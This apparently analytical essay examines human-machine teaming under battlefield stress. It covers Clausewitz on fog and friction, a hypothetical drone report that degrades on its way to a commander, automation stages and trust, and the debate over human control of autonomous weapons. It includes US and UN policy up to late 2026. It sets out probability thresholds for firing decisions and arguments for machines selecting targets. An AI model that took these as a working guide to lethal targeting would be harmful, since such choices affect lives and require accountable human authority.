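# Human-machine teaming under battlefield stress: what fog of war, fatigue and failing communications mean for the design of autonomy

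## How fog, fatigue and broken links shape what a commander knows

Human-machine teaming means giving a task to people and partly autonomous systems together, so that each depends on the other's work. Examples include a soldier who steers a reconnaissance drone while software marks vehicles in the video, and an air-defence crew whose computer ranks incoming missiles by threat. Designers must decide how much the machine does by itself. Much of the research on that question comes from aviation, shipping and industrial control rooms, where operators are usually rested and the data usually arrive. Soldiers and commanders, by contrast, decide on partial and false information, often while exhausted, and communicate over radio links that fail or that an enemy jams.

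There are three competing views of what these conditions imply. The first is that machines should sort information and advise while people judge, because war is too uncertain to delegate judgment to machines. The second is that machines should decide more, because tired people who have lost communications decide late and badly. The third, more sceptical view is that human approval, the usual safeguard, is often too weak to count as control. All three depend on claims about what a commander in battle can know, and how soon.

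### Clausewitz on uncertainty and friction

The problem is usually called fog and friction, terms that go back to Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831), a Prussian general who fought in the Napoleonic Wars. His unfinished treatise *Vom Kriege* (*On War*) appeared in Berlin between 1832 and 1834, after his death. In Book One, Chapter 3, he wrote that three-fourths of the things a commander must reckon with are "hidden more or less in the clouds of great uncertainty", using the fraction as a figure of speech rather than a measurement.

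That wording comes from J. J. Graham's 1873 translation. Graham worked from the second German edition of 1853, as Strachan (2022) notes in *Michael Howard and Clausewitz*, and that edition altered the original in several hundred places. Most readers now use the 1976 translation by Michael Howard and Peter Paret, which is easier to read but has mistranslations of its own, according to Melvin (2022) in *Revisiting the Translators and Translations of Clausewitz's On War*. The two translations differ on the book's best-known image. Graham has clouds, while Howard and Paret have fog, which is what Clausewitz's German word, *Nebel*, means.

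The military historian Eugenia Kiesling pointed out in 2001 that this image is a minor one in the book, where she found the word fog only four times. Two uses concern actual weather, one is a passing comparison for bad light, and only the line about three-quarters of the factors concerns uncertainty. The phrase "fog of war" never occurs. Its first known appearance in print is in an American poem of 1836, and in 1896 a British officer, Lonsdale Hale, defined it as commanders' ignorance of the strength and position of their friends as well as their foes. By contrast, Kiesling counted at least thirteen uses of friction, which covers fear, hardship, bad information and the physical difficulty of moving an army.

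Kiesling counted words in the Howard and Paret translation, so another translation would give different numbers, but her argument does not depend on them. Clausewitz wrote a whole chapter on information in war without using the fog image. She objects mainly to the modern habit of separating fog from friction, with friction as physical hindrance and fog as poor intelligence. Poor intelligence is the one pressure on a commander's mind that technology seems able to fix, so anyone who reduces the other pressures to fog will expect better sensors to fix those too. Armies still use both terms, and the distinction is useful as long as nobody attributes it to Clausewitz. Fog of war is uncertainty about one's own forces, the enemy and the enemy's intentions. Friction is the mass of small difficulties, including exhaustion and chance, that make simple things hard.

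In his seventh chapter, on friction, Clausewitz wrote that "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult" (Graham's translation). He compared this to the experience of a traveller who expects to cover the last two stages of a day's journey before night, then finds no fresh horses at the station, hills ahead and bad roads in the dark. An army meets such trouble everywhere at once, because it consists of individuals and the least important man in a battalion can delay the rest. Danger and physical exertion worsen this the most. Chance adds to it, and his example is the weather. Rain turns a three-hour march into an eight-hour one, and fog stops "a report from reaching the General", so literal fog enters his argument as a communications failure. He thought a general should know friction well enough to overcome it where he can, and should not expect a precision that friction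 rules out.

Clausewitz gives exertion a short chapter, the fifth. He imagined a rule under which only people numb with frost, or dying of hunger and fatigue, could judge the events of a war. Fewer of their judgements would be correct, he thought, but each would accurately reflect the condition of the person making it. He observed that eyewitnesses of a failure sound subdued and despondent, and he took their tone as a measure of how fatigue affects opinion. This is a poor measure because people who have just watched a defeat have other reasons for gloom. Separating the effects of fatigue from those of defeat had to wait for experiments on sleep loss. He was right, though, that generals' own exhaustion also matters, and he wrote that nobody can calculate its effect in advance.

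Clausewitz is harsher in his sixth chapter, on information. He writes that "most reports are false", in Graham's translation, and that fear multiplies the falsehoods, because people believe bad news more readily than good and exaggerate it as they pass it on. He thought an inexperienced officer was lucky when reports contradicted one another, because the contradiction made him examine them. The officer was in more danger when reports supported and embellished one another, until he had to decide in haste and the whole picture turned out to be error and exaggeration. Clausewitz's remedy was to discriminate between reports, guided by "the law of probability" and by knowledge of people.

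New information can also leave a commander less sure, because it arrives piece by piece and each piece may be enough to cast doubt on his plan but not enough to replace it. Clausewitz thought a commander needed two qualities to cope with this. The first, which he called *coup d'oeil*, is the rapid discovery of a truth that an ordinary mind would miss or reach only after long reflection. Some later writers treat this trained eye as a reason not to delegate decisions to machines. The second is resolution, the courage to act on that glimpse of the truth and answer for it. In doubtful cases, he advised commanders to keep to their first opinion until a clear conviction forced them to give it up. He saw that this could turn into obstinacy, which he defined as resisting other people's judgement for no better reason than dislike of contradiction, and he admitted that the two are hard to tell apart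 from the outside.

Clausewitz treated friction mostly as something that befalls an army. *Reconsidering Clausewitz on Friction* (Garard, 2023) recounts that the American fighter pilot and theorist John Boyd objected to this in the margins of his copy, asking why one should not also magnify friction for the enemy's commanders. Electronic jamming is one way to do this. Weather interrupts messages at random, but an opponent who can choose when to jam will do so at the moment of attack, when messages matter most.

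Links also fail without any such help. In June 1815 Napoleon lost touch with Marshal Grouchy, whose corps marched to and fro on the 18th and missed the battle of Waterloo. The military historian Martin van Creveld gives this as a case of friction, though he adds that the exact chain of cause and effect remains obscure. Nearly two centuries later, a US Army battalion with modern networking equipment fought its way towards Baghdad without knowing from one hour to the next where the enemy was, according to Legion Magazine, which drew on a 2004 article in *Technology Review*. One battalion is weak evidence against networks in general. *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War* (2024) argues more cautiously that new sensors, networks and autonomy reduce some kinds of friction, amplify others and may introduce new ones. For example, a platoon leader under fire can call for artillery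 and evacuation by radio, but the radio also brings him advice from every headquarters above him, and he has to enter his position into a portable computer.

### One report on its way to the commander

In a hypothetical case, a small drone with a thermal camera is watching a road at two in the morning, fifteen kilometres from a bridge that a brigade's infantry holds. Five trucks from the brigade's own supply convoy, which has taken a wrong turning, are driving along the road. The brigade commander will have to decide whether to fire artillery at them.

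At the sensor, trees hide two of the trucks and ground mist blurs the rest, so the camera records three warm shapes. Jamming has pushed the drone's satellite navigation a few hundred metres off, so the shapes' coordinates are off by the same amount. Fatigue affects the footage through the person who planned the flight, who may have sent the drone over the road too late to film the convoy at the junction, where the mistake would have been obvious.

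The operator is in the eleventh hour of a shift. The shapes on the screen could be trucks or armoured vehicles, and a frightened man will tend to see armour. Then the link falters and the video freezes. If the screen shows no clock, a frozen picture of a moving column looks just like a live picture of a halted one, and a tired operator is slower to question which it is. The link can no longer carry video, so he types "three armoured vehicles, moving west" and leaves out his doubt about whether they are armoured.

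An analyst at headquarters receives the text without the pictures. She also has a report from a listening post that heard engines in the same area ten minutes earlier. If both reports concern the same vehicles, the second confirms that something is moving but doesn't identify it. A careless reader might take it as confirmation of armour, or count the same three vehicles twice and get six. Clausewitz described this trap of agreeing reports, and avoiding it means asking whether the witnesses knew different things. The analyst would call the operator to find out if she had a working line and a clear head, but if the line is down or she is too tired to think clearly, she passes on the match.

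The staff now plots the column on a map, twenty minutes after the drone filmed it. At thirty kilometres an hour, the vehicles have travelled ten kilometres since then. If the staff officer forgets to write the time beside the symbol, anyone reading the map will think the trucks are ten kilometres behind their actual position. The system that tracks friendly forces can cause a worse error. Jamming has silenced the convoy's transponder, so the map shows no friendly vehicles on the road, and the staff could take this as proof that none are there. A better display would distinguish "no friendly unit" from "no signal from friendly units", but someone would still have to notice the difference at half past two in the morning.

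The commander receives a report, one line among thirty, that enemy armour is approaching the bridge. He has been awake since the previous dawn, and he does not know about the frozen video, the listening post or the silent transponder. If a second drone pass then identifies the vehicles as trucks, he knows more but is less certain. Under Clausewitz's rule he would keep to his first opinion and kill his own drivers. If the armour were real and the second report mistaken, the same rule would save the bridge. The rule works only when the first opinion rested on better evidence than the later doubts, and by this stage of the chain the commander can no longer see what the first opinion rested on.

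The road and the trucks are invented, but the pattern has a precedent. On 7 December 1941, radar operators at Opana Point in Hawaii detected the first wave of Japanese aircraft at 7:02 and reported it. Staff at the information centre mistook the aircraft for American B-17 bombers coming in to refuel. Even a correct identification might well have gone no further, since Oahu had no central operations room for its airspace and the Army and Navy had no ready way to pass information to each other. Commanders had been told to increase their alert, but not given the secret intelligence behind the warning. They had responded by parking aircraft close together to guard them against sabotage. The attack reached those aircraft at 7:55, fifty-three minutes after the radar detection.

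Small losses add up quickly, as a crude calculation shows. If each of the five stages (sensor, operator, analyst, staff, commander) has a 90% chance of handling the essential facts correctly, and the stages are independent, the facts come through all five intact with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If a bad night lowers each stage's chance to 70%, that probability drops to 0.17, or roughly one report in six. Real stages are not independent, because the same night tires everybody and the same jammer freezes the video and cuts off communication with the convoy. The people who might have caught an early mistake therefore lose their means of checking when they need it.

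### Awareness, trust and the stages of automation

The commander lacks situation awareness, a term whose standard definition the human factors researcher Mica Endsley set out in 1995. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* gives its three levels as perceiving the elements of one's surroundings, comprehending their meaning and projecting their likely future status. On the bridge road, perception means knowing that vehicles are heading west at thirty kilometres an hour. Comprehension means understanding that they are the lost convoy. Projection means foreseeing that they will reach the bridge, where nervous infantry may open fire, at about half past two. A person can fail at one level and do well at the next. For example, a staff officer may wrongly believe that an enemy column is approaching, yet correctly calculate when it would arrive.

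Software can take over part of the work at any point along the chain, and the choice of point matters. An older scale ranked automation on ten levels, from all human to all machine. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) observed in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. From there, they offered designers a finer scheme for choosing what to automate, which divides a task into four stages, each of which can run anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic.

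| Stage | Manual, on the bridge road | Automatic, on the bridge road |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | The operator flies the drone and searches the video | The drone flies its own search pattern and picks out warm shapes |
| Information analysis | The analyst compares reports and identifies the vehicles | Software merges the reports and labels the vehicles "armour" |
| Decision selection | The commander weighs firing, waiting or sending another drone | Software selects a target, a battery and a time |
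| Action implementation | A gun crew aims and fires | The gun aims and fires on an electronic order |

The degree of automation is how much of this the machine does. A decision-support system may work at the first three stages but leaves the choice to a person. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Two systems with the same gun and the same commander's button can differ greatly, depending on whether a person or software applied the label "armour". If software applied it, the commander is choosing among options that an automated stage has already shaped.

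His choice then depends partly on trust. In their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation marked by uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a machine. Reliance is a behaviour, and trust and reliance can each occur without the other. A commander may trust the labelling software but have no time to consult it, or distrust it but follow it because the video is down and he has no other source of information.

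Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the machine is in the current conditions. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. Lee and See use the term "resolution" for how finely a person's trust tracks changes in that capability. For example, the labelling software might be right 95% of the time on a clear day and 60% of the time in mist. An officer with good resolution relies on it in clear weather and doubts it in mist. An officer with poor resolution trusts it about equally in both, so their trust may be well calibrated on average but too low on clear days and too high in mist.

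Three kinds of misplaced reliance have names of their own:

- Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice, or missing what it fails to flag, because one relies on it instead of checking. The commander who fires on the convoy because the screen reads "armour" shows the bias, and so does an operator who overlooks a real tank because the software put no box around it.
- Complacency is monitoring a machine less than its reliability warrants. An operator who stops looking at the raw video after a week of correct labels is complacent even on nights when no label is wrong.
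- Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right, as when the software reads "trucks" and the commander, remembering an earlier blunder, fires anyway.

Lee and See use the broader terms misuse, for relying on automation inappropriately, and disuse, for rejecting its capabilities. They illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, and disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Clausewitz's rule about first opinions would help an officer resist a late machine alert whether the alert was mistaken or correct.

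### Approval, veto and limits set in advance

"Human control" can mean different arrangements. Suppose the software has proposed firing on the column. In one arrangement, often called having a human in the loop, the battery does not fire until an officer approves that particular strike. Under a veto, or a human on the loop, the battery fires in thirty seconds unless the officer cancels. In a third, the officer has set limits beforehand. At ten in the evening she authorised the system to engage, until dawn and without further approval, any armoured vehicle on the last five kilometres of road before the bridge.

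Approval and veto lead to different outcomes when the officer does nothing, as tends to happen when she is exhausted or the link is broken. If she has fallen asleep or her message cannot get through, a system that needs her approval does not strike, while one that gives her only a veto does. Neither default is safe in every case. Without her approval the system spares the convoy, but on another night it would let real armour reach the bridge.

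An officer who sets limits in advance does not need a link at the moment of firing, but she must foresee at ten o'clock what will be on the road at two. She set her five-kilometre limit before the convoy took its wrong turning. She can narrow it once she learns of the mistake, provided the system can still receive her order. If it cannot, the trucks' safety depends on whether the software can tell a truck from a tank in the mist.

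## The case for machines that support human judgement

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) bases its case for human judgement on what software does well, whereas many people who want machines to advise and officers to decide start with what it does badly. The reasoning comes from economics. When a good becomes cheaper, the goods people use with it become more valuable, as cheap printers raise the demand for ink. Machine learning has made statistical prediction cheap, and this makes data and judgement more valuable because prediction is of little use without good data and a clear view of what one wants. In war, the data may be poor and the goals disputed, so Goldfarb and Lindsay expect an army that relies more on AI to depend more on its people.

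### What prediction leaves to the commander

Georgia Tech, Lindsay's university, lists the four parts of a decision in this scheme as data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means using known information to infer what is unknown, so labelling a warm shape "truck" counts as prediction even though the truck is already there. Judgement means working out which action best serves one's goals and values.

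Suppose the software gives a probability p that the column on the bridge road is enemy armour. Let B be the harm that firing prevents if it is armour, and C the harm of killing the brigade's own drivers if it is not. If the commander must fire or hold at once, firing is the better bet when p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently when p > C/(B + C). A commander who thinks killing his drivers is four times as bad as letting armour reach the bridge needs p above 0.8, while one who thinks the two are equally bad needs p above 0.5. If the software reports 0.7, the first commander holds and the second fires, and the video contains no evidence about which of them weighs the two harms correctly.

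The same sum shows a gap in the argument. If the software were never wrong, both commanders would fire on armour and spare the convoy, and their disagreement would no longer matter. Better prediction makes judgement more valuable only when it gives people choices they didn't have before, as better sensors often do. An officer who sees three warm shapes has little to base a decision on, but one whose software shows two tanks parked against the wall of an occupied farmhouse has to decide whether destroying the tanks justifies the danger to the people inside.

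Goldfarb and Lindsay's conclusion that people will matter more depends on their claim that machines cannot supply judgement. It does not strictly depend on their claim about poor data. Poor data are a separate reason to keep people in charge, because they make the machine's predictions unreliable. That reason weakens as sensors and data sets improve, but goals remain disputed however good the sensors are.

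The same argument supports letting machines decide more in some tasks. Goldfarb developed the economics with Ajay Agrawal and Joshua Gans in the book *Prediction Machines*. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Prediction Machines*, the three economists think AI works best on "known knowns", where data are rich and predictions trustworthy. A system that shoots down incoming rockets has many recorded trajectories to learn from and a goal that hardly anyone disputes. By this reasoning, it should decide more than a system that picks out vehicles on a road at night.

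Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect that if an army's strength lies in its data and judgement, enemies will adapt by attacking both. In the subtitle of an earlier policy paper, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), they call human judgement an organisational strength and a strategic liability. Relying on it can be a liability because a force that refers every decision to one officer gives the enemy a good reason to jam that officer's communications.

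Even if judgement matters more, the people available may not judge well. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of some 2,000 national security officials, found their intuitions "overwhelmingly overconfident". That result concerns estimates of what is true or likely, which Goldfarb and Lindsay would call prediction, so it is a reason to let software do more of the estimating. It provides little evidence about whether officials weigh outcomes badly. But estimating and weighing outcomes are hard to separate in practice. A commander who overrates his own guess about the column will overrule the software too often, even if his priorities are sound.

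### Johnson's stronger claim

Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, goes further than Goldfarb and Lindsay, arguing that AI cannot reliably complement commanders in making sense of the strategic situation, let alone replace them. He builds on the work of the fighter pilot John Boyd, who described decisions as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. For Johnson, the important part is orientation, the mixture of culture, experience and new information that shapes how people interpret what they observe and what they look for next. Many readers instead thought Boyd was advising them to go round the loop faster than the opponent.

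People who meet something new can reason towards the best available explanation and notice the limits of their own understanding. Machine learning cannot do this, in Johnson's view, because it extends patterns found in past data. War offers few close precedents, and an enemy changes the rules on purpose. Real data on nuclear crises are so scarce that developers would have to rely on simulations. Johnson also doubts that armies can contain the risk by confining AI to tactical tasks, because a tactical strike may have strategic effects.

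His concessions weaken the claim. He grants that AI makes satellite navigation, logistics and the sorting of open-source intelligence faster and more accurate, and that it could reveal unexpected patterns in surveillance data. Most officers would say these uses complement a commander. He attributes the human advantage to a mixture of experience, emotion, culture and luck, but claims only that this gives people "a sporting chance" of clear-eyed judgement. His argument is also conceptual rather than a measured comparison of people with machines.

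The article is also from July 2022, and language models have since become able to propose explanations for unfamiliar evidence and criticise their own answers, so a flat denial that machines can reason in this way is out of date. His point about the enemy has held up better. An opponent who knows what a model has learned to recognise can show it something else, and a model that reasons well from false reports will still reach a false conclusion. Staff officers can be fooled in the same ways, but an enemy who fools one does not necessarily fool the others.

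### Whether the trained eye survives

Johnson assumes that commanders have the judgement that war demands. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) fear that commanders will lose that judgement. They stress that *coup d'oeil*, Clausewitz's term for a commander's trained eye, grows through education, experience and repeated practice. An officer who accepts one AI recommendation after another gets less of that practice.

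They describe three processes. Automation bias leads officers to defer to the machine instead of using their own judgement. "Algorithmic monoculture" sets in when many headquarters use similar models, so that all of them miss the same deception and nobody is left who sees the situation differently. "Delegated infopolitik" is their name for political and ethical choices hidden in software design. For example, a developer who sets the labelling software to display "armour" at 60% confidence has already made part of the commander's decision about which mistake is worse, and the commander may never learn that the setting exists.

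As evidence that people defer to machines, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time even when these were demonstrably wrong. That figure depends heavily on how easily people could spot the error. It also measures what people do at the time, but the article mainly claims that they lose a skill over years. To test that, researchers would have to train some officers with the software and others without it, then take the software away and compare the two groups.

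Brittain-Hale and Soldaat defend human judgement, but they argue that relying on a system that recommends and leaves the choice to a person erodes that judgement. If they are right, their claim is a problem for the view it is meant to support, because defenders of human judgement ask for exactly this kind of system. They want military academies to keep officers in practice. Commanders would write out their reasoning for the record, colleagues would be assigned to contest it, and staffs would keep a way of working without computers. These habits are sensible for a staff college, but a brigade headquarters will have less time for them at half past two in the morning.

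### What Petrov's decision can show

Defenders of human judgement often cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel who was on duty on 26 September 1983 in a bunker south of Moscow, where a new satellite system was meant to detect American missile launches. Shortly after midnight the system reported one launch, then four more. Relations with the United States were very bad, and three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, but his report would shape what his superiors told the leadership. He reported a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

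Petrov correctly rejected a machine's alarm, using knowledge of American strategy that the satellite system did not have. He also exercised judgement in Goldfarb and Lindsay's narrow sense, because he had to decide which mistake would be worse. Thirty years later he put the odds that the alarm was real at fifty-fifty, so the evidence alone could not settle what he should report.

Petrov's case cannot show how often people manage this. By the usual 95% standard, one success in one trial is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%. Even that calculation assumes that nobody chose the case because of its outcome, and people retell Petrov's story because it ended well. In Hawaii in 1941, staff also drew on background knowledge, but they used it to explain away a correct radar warning from Opana Point. A habit of distrusting instruments would therefore have helped Petrov but led to the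 same mistake in Hawaii. Petrov also had a working telephone and could expect ground radar to confirm or rule out an attack within minutes, while an officer facing jamming may have neither.

### When software does what people called judgement

All of these arguments depend on a distinction between prediction and judgement, but software is increasingly used for both. The technology company Scale AI uses the term "agentic warfare" for systems that plan, test and carry out actions in several steps (Just Security, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, 2026). Under this scheme, AI agents would propose courses of action to commanders, a task that a staff officer in 2020 would have called judgement.

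Machines can move from prediction into judgement because a person's judgement can itself be predicted. The Strategy Bridge gives the example of a self-driving car, whose designers ask what a human would do if a truck pulled out in front. With enough recorded driving, software can predict this. Similarly, software trained on hundreds of a commander's decisions could estimate how he weighs his drivers against the bridge, and apply his threshold for him. Few commanders leave a record of hundreds of comparable decisions, and the reviewer warns that data from car drivers would not suit soldiers driving tanks. However, exercises and simulations could reduce this shortage of data.

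Defining whatever a machine does as prediction would save the argument, but only by reducing "judgement belongs to people" to the claim that people do what machines cannot do yet. A case Johnson discusses suggests a better defence. A NATO command and Johns Hopkins University have been working on a digital assistant that helps decide which casualties to treat first. Software may well predict who will die without treatment, and may even predict whom most medics would treat first. But whether a badly wounded civilian should wait behind a soldier is a question of policy, and predicting what medics usually do does not show that their practice is the right rule. Somebody with the authority to set the rule has to adopt it.

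The argument then rests on who is entitled to decide rather than who is able to, so progress in AI does not undermine it. A machine might state a tired commander's priorities more accurately than he could, but they would still be his to change. However, this version of the argument justifies less human involvement. A person must set the priorities but does not obviously have to approve each shot, since an officer who sets limits at ten in the evening has already exercised her authority.

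### Law and responsibility

The legal argument is similar. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, to take precautions, and to refrain from attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Telling a tank from a tractor is mostly prediction, but deciding what harm is excessive calls for judgement because civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit.

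Campaigners add an argument about responsibility. *Statement on Box V* (2026), which the Stop Killer Robots coalition of non-governmental organisations delivered at the United Nations talks in Geneva, says that responsibility and accountability are possible only with "meaningful human control over weapons systems". The reasoning is that people can fairly be blamed for a death only if they could have foreseen and prevented it. A government can make commanders answer for every strike, but that does not make it fair to blame them for one they could neither foresee nor stop.

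Just Security describes a case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the swarm then searches the area for single tanks and strikes something unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander is responsible, because the target the commander approved was a formation that no longer exists.

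This argument would hold even if machines made fewer mistakes than people, because it concerns who answers for the mistakes. But if a machine killed fewer civilians than a tired crew, keeping the crew would mean more civilian deaths, and those who insist on it should say how many more they would accept. A person can answer for a system only if they understand it well enough to foresee roughly what it will do once they set it going. That is much harder with a swarm over a moving battle than with a gun that covers a single stretch of road for ten minutes.

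### What official rules require

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the basis of American policy, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. That standard has no agreed definition, according to Just Security, and it does not require constant control. American diplomats explained in 2016 that the standard was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances.

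The directive requires weapons to keep their engagements within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise to break off or request further input from an operator. Displays must make clear what the system will do and what the operator has to do. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Exemptions from this approval include semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack.

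The officer at the bridge authorised her system to engage any armoured vehicle on five kilometres of road until dawn. The Pentagon's examples of a specific target group are narrower, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and Just Security suggests they may exclude a class as broad as "any armored vehicle". On that reading, her system is an autonomous weapon and needs the senior reviews, but the directive does not forbid it. Her advance limits could count as appropriate human judgement, so the American standard is compatible with letting machines decide a good deal.

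Armies can also give a weapon less autonomy than it is capable of. The American arms company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to engage.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that requires the Pentagon to update the directive, as DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported. The Pentagon had ninety days, until 3 September, and the update was still pending in late July. The memorandum is meant to speed up the adoption of AI, though the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) also promises systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable". Commanders at every level remain personally accountable, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026). In a letter,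 Gallego (2026), a US senator, doubted that ninety days allowed enough analysis of the dangers to American troops and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire.

Congress may write the standard into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June repeats the phrase about appropriate human judgement and adds requirements. Systems would have to let operators supervise and stop them, and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The draft would keep autonomy and AI out of any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, the closest any of these texts comes to Petrov's case. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

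The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. Their group of experts works from a draft text. The December 2025 version, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and would bar states from acquiring weapons they cannot use in compliance with the laws of war, except for training and for developing countermeasures. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The ICRC's *working paper on critical elements for inclusion in a legally binding instrument* (2026) goes further than the draft. It recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks.

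The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a commitment to binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Around 100 countries had backed binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. Some observers and former military officials now say states should be ready to negotiate elsewhere.

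## The case for letting machines decide more

Even the arguments for human judgement allow a weapon to fire within limits an officer set hours earlier. People who want machines to decide more argue that frightened and tired soldiers judge badly, that people react too slowly, and that an enemy can cut soldiers off from their weapons. These problems call for different amounts of autonomy. For instance, firing a gun by remote control from a safe bunker removes much of the operator's fear but doesn't prevent jamming.

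### Fear, anger and exhaustion

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. He expected them to harm fewer civilians than people would in the same circumstances, though not to be perfect. His first reason is that a robot need not protect itself. A soldier who cannot tell whether an approaching man is armed may die if he waits to find out, but a commander can send a robot closer and accept its loss.

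The bridge road example shows how much this could matter. The commander who thought killing his own drivers was four times as bad as letting armour through had a threshold for firing of 4/(1 + 4), or 0.8. If only a robot stood in the armour's way, and losing it was a tenth as bad as letting the armour through in the first case, the threshold would rise to 4/(0.1 + 4), or about 0.98. He could then hold fire and wait for better evidence in cases where infantry at the bridge could not.

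A remotely operated gun would raise the threshold just as far, because its operator is safe too. This first reason supports taking people out of danger, but not taking the decision away from them. Arkin answers that distance has its own dangers. He cites press reports that blamed drone crews for civilian deaths, and a literature on "numbed killing", in which people who kill from far away stop thinking of their targets as human.

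Arkin also argues that designers can build robots without fear or anger, and that software can combine more reports than a person could in the time available. He adds that robots might avoid scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. His example is the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's computers had recorded the airliner climbing, while crew members reported it descending towards them. But software can make a similar mistake without stress. If most of the vehicles in its training data were enemy armour, it will tend to label an ambiguous shape "armour".

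Arkin's main evidence of human failings is a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq by the Surgeon General's Office. About 10% admitted mistreating noncombatants, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should count as insurgents. Those who were very angry were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants. The survey counted hitting, kicking and needless damage to property as mistreatment, so the 10% figure does not measure unlawful killing. His evidence on exhaustion is a Second World War study in which 98% of surviving troops had some psychiatric trauma after 60 days of continuous combat. Experiments on sleep loss provide better evidence about tired operators.

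He also cites American interviews with 400 men. Only 15% had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had the opportunity. Historians have since doubted these figures. If they are even roughly right, they also count against his argument, because soldiers who are reluctant to kill spare some people a machine would shoot.

If a machine made fewer wrongful attacks than people under the same conditions, an army would have a strong reason to use it under those conditions. Arkin admitted that it was "too early to tell" whether anyone could build such a machine. His list of unsolved problems included distinguishing combatants from civilians, turning the laws of war into rules a machine can apply in real time, and making clear who is responsible. Software recognises vehicles far better now than when he wrote, but whether a man with a shovel is a combatant depends partly on his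 intent, which a camera cannot record.

Some critics would oppose autonomous weapons even if they made fewer mistakes. The ethics paper *Robots and Respect* reviews two rounds of debate between Arkin and his opponents and defends the view that these weapons are evil in themselves. It concedes that the foundations of this view are weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but argues that they are strong enough to support a ban.

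### Speed, from missiles to whole campaigns

Warships' missile defences have automatic modes because people cannot approve every shot in time. A radar twenty metres above the sea cannot detect a missile flying at a height of five metres until it is about 27 kilometres away, because the curve of the earth hides it. At 300 metres a second, slightly below the speed of sound, the missile covers that distance in 90 seconds. At three times that speed, it takes 30 seconds. If eight of the slower missiles appear together and an officer takes fifteen seconds to approve each shot, they reach the ship as he finishes approving the sixth. In practice he has even less time, because the interceptors also need time to fly.

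When the deadline is this short, the ship must fire automatically or go undefended. An officer still decides when to switch the automatic mode on, so humans keep some control even though they cannot approve each shot. Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024) make a similar point about military teams in general in *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, a policy guide from workshops in London and Washington. They argue that fighting with so little time to decide requires some autonomy, but that this changes how humans and machines divide the work without eliminating the people.

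Success at sea may not carry over to a town. Hardly anything except a missile flies towards a ship at that speed and height, but a town is full of harmless vehicles. Suppose software flags 99% of hostile objects and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If nine of ten fast, low objects at sea are missiles, almost everything it flags is a missile. In a town with 1,000 vehicles, of which ten are hostile, it flags about ten hostile vehicles and about ten harmless ones, so about half of the vehicles it flags are harmless even though its error rates haven't changed. Attackers in a town also often have more than 90 seconds, which weakens the case for speed. Air defence systems make mistakes too. American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

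The military historian James Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, extends the argument from single weapons to command as a whole. He predicts that in wars after 2030 AI will entirely control at least the decisive early engagements, and that any country that keeps humans in or on the loop will lose. Both predictions depend on artificial general intelligence, meaning models that do every cognitive task at least as well as people, which he expects by 2035 even on cautious assumptions. He calls today's AI narrow, which is odd given that, as he notes, models already write as much as 80% of their own code.

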